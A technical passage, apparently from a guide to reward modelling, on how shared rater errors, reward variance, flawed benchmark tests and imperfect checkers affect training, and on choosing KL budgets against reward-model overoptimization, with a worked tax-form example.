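The last row distinguishes between the explanations. In a sample of 200, hard pairs would produce one or two cases in which at least eight raters contradict the panel, while the misunderstanding would produce about twelve. A large majority against the panel is strong evidence of shared error because people who are guessing rarely agree that much.

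The majority vote is more accurate under the shared misunderstanding than under guessing, but its errors are more dangerous for training. A reward model that learns from guesses will give the two answers in a hard pair about the same score, so training favors neither. Little is lost if the panel considers the answers nearly equal, but if it sees a clear difference, the crowd lacks the knowledge to judge such pairs. Under a shared misunderstanding, the reward model gives the worse answer the higher score, and a strong reward then makes that answer more common.

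The judges in Kohli's data often made the same errors. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in 1,000. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. To test whether hard items caused the shared errors, Kohli sorted the items by how much the human annotators disagreed, then simulated independent judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty. The simulated majority was right 94% of the time and the real one 72%. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. Items that are hard for models but not for people could account for some of the rest. Reading the unanimous errors showed that half of them came from judges wrongly seeing a contradiction.

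A single correlation can also miss shared error. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority votes become less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify this pattern, and here the panel's verdicts serve as that set.

Suppose the tax-form team finds twelve pairs on which a large majority of raters disagrees with the panel, and a second group of experts sides with the panel on eleven. In most of these, the raters preferred an answer that treated a tax deduction as a credit. A deduction lowers a person's taxable income, while a credit lowers the tax itself, so the preferred answer overstates the saving. The team now knows that it has to correct this misunderstanding and can choose the cheapest way to do so when it divides up its budget.

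### Checking individual raters

Some of the noise may come from a few careless workers. The usual check is to compare each worker's verdicts with an expert's, but this works badly when most pairs are close. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who reads a fraction $\eta$ of pairs with care and guesses on the rest. The rater agrees with the expert with probability

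$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ is close to 1 if the pairs are clear-cut and the two people see them alike, and close to 0 if the pairs are toss-ups. With $c = 0.2$, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 60% of the time and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 58% of the time. Telling them apart takes a very large sample. On three of the four preference datasets in the paper, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per rater even under optimistic assumptions.

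The paper's alternative is to show the same rater some pairs twice. If a careful rater repeats a verdict 95% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats it 86% of the time, however close the pairs are. This test detects only noise, because a rater who confuses deductions with credits will do so both times and get a perfect score for consistency.

### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

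Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons outside its training data that it predicts correctly. If the crowd that labeled the training data also labeled these comparisons, they contain the crowd's shared errors too. Under the shared misunderstanding described above, a reward model that agreed with the panel on every pair would match only 75% of held-out crowd verdicts, while a model that had also learned the crowd's mistake would match 81%. A team relying on held-out accuracy would therefore choose the worse model.

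Testing against the panel's verdicts solves this problem, but accuracy still depends on which answers the test contains, and accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that these gaps can matter as much as the ranking.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is as accurate as one that scores them 0, 0.5 and 1 in the same order. But the policy learns from the differences. With two possible answers, if A has a score of $r_A$ and a probability of $p$, the slope of the average score with respect to the log-odds of A is

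$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

At $p = 20\%$, a gap of 1 gives a slope of 0.16 and a gap of 0.02 gives 0.0032, so learning starts 50 times more slowly with the smaller gap, although the ranking is the same. The general measure is the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy produces. In this example it is $p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)^2$.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth, the minimum time grows tenfold. This holds for both the score used in training and the gold reward, which is the quality the designers actually want. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with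 an almost wholly inaccurate one, provided the inaccurate model scores a single good answer much higher than all the others.

The best reward model therefore depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to good answer X, and another only to good answer Y. A policy that sometimes produces X but almost never Y will learn quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces Y but almost never X.

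The researchers used an existing high-quality reward model as the gold reward and trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters against several substitutes for it. They trained some substitutes on comparisons of the language model's own outputs and others on comparisons of outputs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made another by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores while keeping their ranking. All the rewards were on a common scale.

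| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps raised quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the substitutes raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative sign is partly due to the reward model that the researchers built to be accurate but slow to raise quality. An average of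 variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

Accuracy still matters. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the substitutes and could start to fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given quality at a smaller KL divergence. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy. But it was inaccurate, and the gain did not carry over to the gold reward. For best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

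The audit should check for low reward variance directly by sampling several answers to each of the 200 prompts, scoring them, and comparing the spread of scores within each prompt with the differences that the panel sees. If the panel finds clear differences between answers whose scores are nearly equal, the reward model has not learned to recognize those differences. Multiplying the scores alone cannot fix low variance, because it also widens the gaps that come from errors, as GRPO's rescaling does.

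### Errors in automated scoring

Replacing human evaluators with a program removes tiredness and guessing, but the program can still be wrong. In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used programming benchmarks, in which hidden tests determine whether a model has solved a real software problem. These benchmarks measure finished models, but developers also use similar test suites as training rewards.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because a strong model did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description did not specify. One test required a function with a name that did not appear in the instructions,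 so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not include. The benchmark was released with these flaws although three experts had reviewed every problem.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, audited it as well and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents investigated tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and put the share at 27.4%. A separate review by five engineers per task put it at 34.1%. Both groups examined only tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could have missed other broken tasks. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The engineers chose incomplete tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the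 agents in 4.1%.

Checkers used for training make the same two kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* collects measurements of how often checkers accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. The last column below is 100% minus both rates, which is the remaining gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers.

| Checker | Accepts wrong answers | Rejects correct answers | Remaining reward gap |
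|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, math | 0% | 10.4% | 90% |
| Language model, math | 33.6% | 16.2% | 50% |
| Trained reward model, math | 2.0% | 39.2% | 59% |
| Weak judge with a medical rubric | 10.3% | 6.8% | 83% |
| Weak judge with a science rubric | 19.8% | 4.4% | 76% |

For the two judges, the figures refer to single criteria in a rubric, not whole answers. The sources used different test sets, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods, but they show that checkers differ in the direction of their errors. The direction matters even when the remaining gap is the same. In one programming experiment with a gap of 30%, a policy scored 16.0 when the checker mostly erred by rejecting correct answers and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. With an accurate checker, it scored 20.8.

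Wrong rejections mainly waste training data. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based math checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. During training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all answers. At one point it found no correct answer for 50% of the prompts, when the true figure was 35%. The policy learns nothing from prompts with no answer marked correct, so the checker was discarding useful problems, especially early in training.

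A fixed test suite that passes a bad program once will pass it every time, so its errors are not noise. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the source of the earlier example of faulty tests that did little damage, describes such errors as persistent, specific to each task and always in favor of wrong code.

An error rate measured on a fixed set of answers may become inaccurate as training changes the policy. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checker that had no access to reference answers and caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep their estimate current by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second checker during training. This reveals only wrong rejections, so a developer also has to recheck some accepted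 answers to find wrong acceptances.

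## How hard to optimize for a given quality of measurement

An audit shows a team how noisy its ratings are and how much of the error more ratings would remove. The team can then decide how strongly to select for high scores. Noisier ratings usually call for weaker selection when the budget is fixed. But if a policy gets worse under strong optimization, the scores must have some fault besides ordinary random error.

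### More candidates or more ratings of each

Suppose a developer can pay for 32 ratings of answers to one prompt and will keep the answer with the highest average rating. The developer could rate 32 candidates once each, 16 candidates twice each, or 8 candidates four times each. Having more candidates makes it more likely that a very good answer is among them, but it leaves fewer ratings for each, so the developer is less likely to recognize that answer.

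Let the true quality of the candidates be normally distributed with variance 1, and let each rating add an independent normal error with variance $V$. The average of $k$ ratings then has a variance of $1 + V/k$. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the winner's average rating lies $m_N\sqrt{1+V/k}$ above the mean. Only a fraction $1/(1+V/k)$ of that lead is real quality, and the rest is luck. The expected gain in quality is therefore

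$$\frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1 + V/k}}$$

where $m_N$ is 2.07 for 32 candidates, 1.77 for 16, 1.42 for 8 and 1.03 for 4.

| Candidates × ratings of each | $V = 0$ | $V = 1$ | $V = 4$ | $V = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 1 | 2.07 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 16 × 2 | 1.77 | 1.44 | 1.02 | 0.59 |
| 8 × 4 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 4 × 8 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

When the noise variance is 1, the developer should rate 32 candidates once each. When the variance is 4, rating 16 candidates is slightly better than rating 8, and when it is 16, rating 8 is best. As the ratings get noisier, the best KL divergence falls from 2.5 nats to 1.8 and then to 1.2, by the usual formula for best-of-N. A neighboring split is only slightly worse, so a rough estimate of the noise is enough.

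The developer selects less strongly here because candidates and repeat ratings are paid for from the same budget. If each candidate could have only one rating, more candidates would always help. With a variance of 4, the gain would be 0.64 with 8 candidates, 0.79 with 16 and 0.93 with 32.

Shared error changes the best split between the number of candidates and the number of ratings for each. Suppose that half of an error variance of 4 is the same for every rating of a given answer. Repeat ratings then reduce only the other half, and the gains become 0.93 for 32 candidates rated once each, 0.88 for 16 rated twice and 0.76 for 8 rated four times. In this case, the developer should go back to rating many candidates once each.

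Automated judges often make the same errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed computing budget between generating answers and checking them. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote among more judges can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct, if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. With many candidate answers to choose from, this happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

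Each fixed rule Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, did at least 2.5 percentage points worse than the best split in at least one setting. He instead estimates the error rates and their correlations from a small labeled sample, then calculates the success rate of each possible split. On new problems, this method came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best split.

The 32-rating example also involves only one round of selection. Training repeats the selection many times, and with a fixed number of ratings, rating each candidate more than once leaves fewer rounds. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (Wang and Lu, 2026) examines algorithms that propose a group of candidates, rank them by noisy scores, move toward the best ones and start again. With 3,200 evaluations and 32 candidates per round, such an algorithm can run for 100 rounds if it rates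 each candidate once, but for only 25 if it rates each four times.

The candidates just above and just below the cut-off are the hardest to rank, because they are nearly equal in quality. The number of ratings needed to separate two candidates grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the ratings needed. Wang and Lu instead rate most candidates once, re-rate a few to estimate the noise, and give each candidate a weight that reflects its chance of ranking highly. This worked better than standard methods when noise often changed the ranking and evaluations were scarce. When the ranking was already reliable, the extra ratings were wasted, so their algorithm first runs a quick test and can switch back to the standard method.

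They did not test language models, but the argument applies to any training in which each step gets fresh, independent noise. It does not apply to the errors of a finished reward model, which stay the same from step to step.

### How quality rises and then falls

With a real reward model, stronger selection eventually makes outputs worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge thousands of outputs at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized against the proxies and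 recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

On one prompt, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the highest was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and on this one the gold score had recovered by 30,000 answers. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly, peaks and then falls as the number of answers grows, while the proxy score keeps rising.

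Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in these formulas are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the proxy's faults lower it. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the reference policy, where its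 slope is infinite.

To find the best strength for best-of-N, set the derivative $\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}} d$ to zero. The peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad \text{with a gain of } \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

Suppose that $\alpha_{\text{bon}}$ is 1 and a more accurate reward model lowers $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ from 0.25 to 0.20.

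| $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ | Best KL divergence | Candidates needed | Gain at the best KL | Gain at 4 nats | Gain at 6.25 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 nats | about 150 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.20 | 6.25 nats | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

The improved reward model justifies stronger optimization, as the economic rule would suggest, but most of the improvement comes from the better reward model alone. With that model at the old strength of 4 nats, the gain is 1.20, and the developer needs more than nine times as many candidates to raise it to 1.25. If the developer increases the strength without improving the reward model, the gain falls to 0.94. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a moderate error in the KL budget does little damage in either direction, but at 16 nats with the first reward model, no gain remains.

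For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$ and is far more sensitive to the constants. With $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 1$, lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the best KL divergence from 7.4 to 20 nats and the gain from 1.36 to 1.79. A KL budget that suits one reward model can therefore be much too small or too large for another.

A developer also can't reuse a KL budget from best-of-N for reinforcement learning. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Some of that divergence may come from changes to the outputs that affect neither reward model's score. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

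#### Effects of data and model size

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ constant across all sizes, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$.

More comparisons also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold preferences hardly better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the gold reward, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The researchers found no clean formula for how the constants depended on the amount of data.

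Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The test compared only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

#### The KL penalty

The researchers also varied the KL penalty. Adding a penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Policies with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence and stopped at different points on it, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early.

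If this holds generally, a developer can limit reward strength by adding a penalty or by choosing when to stop training, whichever is easier to control, but the penalty would not make a given distance from the reference policy safer. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm already slows the policy's drift from the reference policy by limiting how far it moves at each step.

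#### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization also occurs in direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, and in two related methods. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of the KL coefficient, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

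Performance again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many of the runs with loose limits performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence and about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the better and worse answers, showed little or no decline.

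### How many comparisons a strong reward needs

The amount of data should affect the best KL budget, but Gao's formulas do not include it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that includes both. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. Their model contains a large set of possible answers, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of these answers suitable. The developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing their rewards or the prompt to come. The expected gain in gold reward over the reference policy is then at most

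$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If $p$ is 0.01, $\log(1+2pM)$ is 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 7.1 for 60,000. With a KL budget of 4 nats, the limit is $2.83\sigma$ in both cases. With a budget of 10 nats, the extra comparisons raise the limit from $3.26\sigma$ to $3.77\sigma$.

#### Where the limit comes from

The proof treats the two quantities separately. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any function under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of that function's exponential under the reference policy. Apply this to $t$ times the reward's distance above its mean, for any positive $t$. The reference policy chooses without regard to rewards, so the reward of its answers is normal and the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

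$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This minimum grows with the square root of $K$, as Gao and colleagues found in the rising part of their curves.

A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy has no information about other answers, so choosing one of them yields only the average reward. It therefore cannot do better than choosing the best of about $2pM$ answers, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean.

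Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get close to the limit by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair once, which reveals their complete order. The policy then draws a random group of about $e^K$ suitable answers and returns the highest-ranked one. The logarithm of the number of ranked answers is about half as large as the logarithm in the limit, so the gain can fall short by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ when $M$ is large.

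Random errors in the comparisons do not change this pattern. The researchers assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and they rank answers by the share of comparisons they win. Under these assumptions, the loss caused by wrong verdicts shrinks to zero as the number of answers grows. With a finite number of comparisons, however, noisier raters reduce the gain the proof guarantees.

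#### What it implies for the KL budget

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the budget $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller $K$ leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization.

The parameter $p$ represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The advice therefore specifies how the budget should change, but not where it should start. When only $M$ changes, $p$ nearly cancels out. Going from 10,000 to 60,000 comparisons supports a budget about $\log 6$, or 1.8, nats larger whether $p$ is 1 or 0.01.

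For best-of-N, the KL divergence is roughly $\log N - 1$, so 1.8 more nats means six times as many candidates. The number of candidates can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The gain grows much more slowly. If it is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing $M$ from 10,000 to 60,000 comparisons raises it by about 9%, and doubling from 30,000 to 60,000 raises it by 3%. These percentages would be higher if comparisons carried over poorly between prompts. At $p = 0.01$, the limit itself rises by 16% when $M$ goes from 10,000 to 60,000.

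#### The experiments

To test the dependence on $M$, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts that people had submitted to a public chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 answers to each from a small language model, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The gold reward model labeled the pairs. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labeled pairs.

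For each proxy, the researchers ran best-of-$N$ with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $N$. They fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to these peaks, using ten reward models for each fit. The table gives each curve's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the peaks that it accounts for.

| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
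|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, correct labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out a gain proportional to $M$ or its square root. They do not settle whether the gain follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. For the smallest proxy, no statistical test could distinguish them. With correct labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the two larger proxies.

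The researchers made the labels noisy by drawing each one at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The logarithmic pattern held even though this error rate is higher than the crowd's 25% in the tax-form case. But the errors were independent and most common between answers of similar quality, so the test provides little evidence about a crowd that shares a misunderstanding.

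The experiments have other limits:

- Another reward model supplied the gold reward in these experiments, as in Gao's. If human raters misjudge what people actually need, training can go wrong in ways that neither study would detect.
- Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They used best-of-N and a calculation that reweights the 8,192 sampled answers by the exponential tilt. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the reference policy and produce answers that never appear in such a sample.
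- Every prompt in the training data had 300 comparisons, so a larger $M$ also meant more prompts. The benefit may come partly from variety, and a developer who buys more comparisons on the same prompts may gain less.
- The fits describe how high the peak is. They do not test the advice about where it lies, which rests on the theory.

The theory assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed. On each of the four prompts the researchers inspected, the distribution was not quite normal, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, but the theory still fit closely.

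### Why random error alone does not cause a decline

In the 32-rating example, the expected quality of the winner kept rising with the number of candidates, however noisy the ratings were. This follows from a general property of normal errors. Suppose that a score is the gold reward plus an independent normal error with a mean of zero, and that both variances are the same for every answer. The expected gold reward of an answer whose score lies $s$ above the mean is then

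$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of gold reward}}{\text{variance of gold reward} + \text{variance of error}}$$

above the mean of the gold reward. With a reward variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, the factor is one fifth. Each additional point of score brings only a fifth of a point of quality, but it never reduces quality. Raising the average score by any method therefore raises the average gold reward too.

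Gao and colleagues apply this argument to their own curves. Since their gold rewards did fall, they conclude that the errors must violate these assumptions or that the proxy has some other flaw. Rater noise cannot explain the fall, because their gold reward model labeled every comparison without error. They mostly attribute it to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and strong optimization then produces answers that are far too long.

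A second argument applies even if the errors are not normally distributed. Suppose each answer's score is the correct posterior mean, which is the average gold reward implied by the available evidence. Any policy's expected score then equals its expected gold reward. A larger KL budget allows every policy that a smaller one does, so raising the budget cannot lower the best attainable expected score or the expected gold reward of the policy that attains it.

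Aouad and colleagues use this equality in their proof. In their model, exceeding the recommended KL budget is therefore wasteful but harmless. Their warning about overoptimization applies only if real reward models are not correct posterior means.

#### When some scores are noisier than others

The condition that all errors have the same variance is easy to overlook. In an invented example, all answers have a gold reward with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores 99% of them perfectly. The other 1% are of an unfamiliar kind, and their scores contain a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 24.

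| Candidates | Expected gold reward of the highest-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 |

With 100 candidates, the winner is usually a familiar answer whose score reflects its quality. With 1,000, about ten are unfamiliar, and the highest-scoring of these usually beats every familiar answer, even though its score is nearly all error. Dividing the scores of unfamiliar answers by 25 would prevent this decline in quality by turning those scores into correct posterior means. But a Bradley-Terry reward model outputs a single number with no measure of its reliability, so the usual procedure doesn't make this correction.

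A decline can also come from errors whose distribution has heavy tails, or from distortion.

#### Pass-or-fail checks

A checker that accepts or rejects answers has a similar ceiling. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and that the checker accepts correct answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The developer submits one of the accepted answers at random. Each candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct answer after $N$ candidates is

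$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The success rate never falls as $N$ grows, but it cannot exceed $a/s$, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If $p = 0.3$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, this ceiling is 66%. Eight candidates already reach 65%, so more candidates add almost nothing. A better checker with $f = 0.05$ raises the ceiling to 89%, and doubling the candidates from 8 to 16 then becomes worthwhile because it raises the success rate from 84% to 88%.

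A model can find correct answers much more often than a simple selection method picks them. With enough attempts, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems in a math set, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

### Choosing less strictly among the candidates

Best-of-N always returns the top-scoring candidate, even if its lead is tiny or its score is suspiciously high. A softer version picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/T)$, where a lower temperature $T$ favors high scores more strongly. With four candidates scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the top one is chosen 98% of the time at $T = 0.25$, 64% at $T = 1$ and 46% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N.

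*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes which temperature is best when the score is imperfect. It derives an upper limit on how far the method falls short of the best possible policy. Stricter selection shrinks one term in this limit by wasting fewer good candidates, but increases another by giving more weight to the reward model's largest errors. If the score is accurate, only the first effect remains and the strictest selection is best. An intermediate temperature can give a smaller upper limit when the score is inaccurate. The analysis supports an intermediate optimum but doesn't locate it, because the temperature that minimizes the upper limit may not minimize the actual shortfall.

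In an experiment, the researchers generated answers with a 1-billion-parameter model and used a language-model judge as the gold reward. When they selected answers with a weak reward model, quality declined at large $N$, and softer selection reduced the decline. A developer can therefore reduce excessive optimization by raising $T$ as well as by lowering $N$. Testing a different $T$ takes little compute because it needs no new candidates or scores.

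### A KL budget for the tax-form team

The tax-form team can find its starting point with a pilot. Suppose it buys 10,000 crowd comparisons, fits a reward model and has the expert panel judge the best-of-N winners at several values of $N$. Suppose also that the panel likes the answers best at about 150 candidates, or 4 nats. If the team then expands its data to 60,000 comparisons, Aouad's rule suggests trying about 900 candidates, or 5.8 nats. The 1,800 dollars the team spent on its audit hardly affect this, because the logarithm changes so slowly.

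If the team trains a policy instead, it can translate the increase into a new KL penalty coefficient, $\beta$. For normally distributed scores with a variance of 1, the exponential tilt produces a KL divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$, so moving from 4 to 5.8 nats means lowering $\beta$ from 0.35 to 0.29. Real runs often end at a different distance, so the team should measure the divergence it reaches. It also needs a separate pilot for reinforcement learning, since 4 nats was the best distance only for best-of-N.

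No KL budget will correct the crowd's confusion between deductions and credits. Suppose one candidate in five contains this mistake and the reward model has learned to prefer such answers to any correct one. With 10 candidates, at least one contains the mistake 89% of the time, and best-of-N then returns a mistaken answer. With 150 candidates, this is practically certain. The team would have to give up nearly all selection on these questions to avoid the mistake, so it has to correct the comparisons before increasing the reward strength.

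## How to spend the evaluation budget

A team can spend its evaluation budget on more pairs, more ratings of each pair, better raters, closer supervision of raters, or more computation for automated judges. These options address different errors, but none of them removes distortion.

| Purchase | Effect on noise | Effect on shared error |
|---|---|---|
| More pairs | The reward model averages it out across similar pairs | None |
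| More ratings of each pair | Averages it out within the pair | None, but makes it visible |
| Better raters or instructions | Fewer slips | Corrects errors that come from missing knowledge |
| Supervision and bonuses | Less guessing | None, unless the checks test for it |
| More judge computation | Repeated verdicts average out random variation | Longer reasoning may correct some of it |

### What a noisy label is worth

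Random errors shrink the differences that a reward model learns from. Suppose that the panel prefers answers with a worked example in 60% of pairs and answers without one in 40%, a margin of 20 points. If each crowd verdict matches the panel's with probability $q$ and the errors are random, the crowd's margin is only $2q-1$ times as large. At $q$ = 75%, it is 10 points. A developer can recover the true margin by dividing by $2q-1$, but this also multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1/(2q-1)^2$. Matching the precision of one panel verdict therefore takes about $1/(2q-1)^2$ crowd labels, so each label counts for about

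$$(2q-1)^2$$

of a panel verdict. A crowd label that is right 75% of the time counts for 0.25, and an expert label that is right 95% of the time counts for 0.81.

A second rating of the same pair adds less than a first rating of a new one. Three crowd labels count for 0.75 when each is on a different pair, but only 0.47 when all three are on one pair and combined by majority vote, which is right 84% of the time. Giving a unanimous vote more weight than a two-to-one vote raises the 0.47 only to 0.52.

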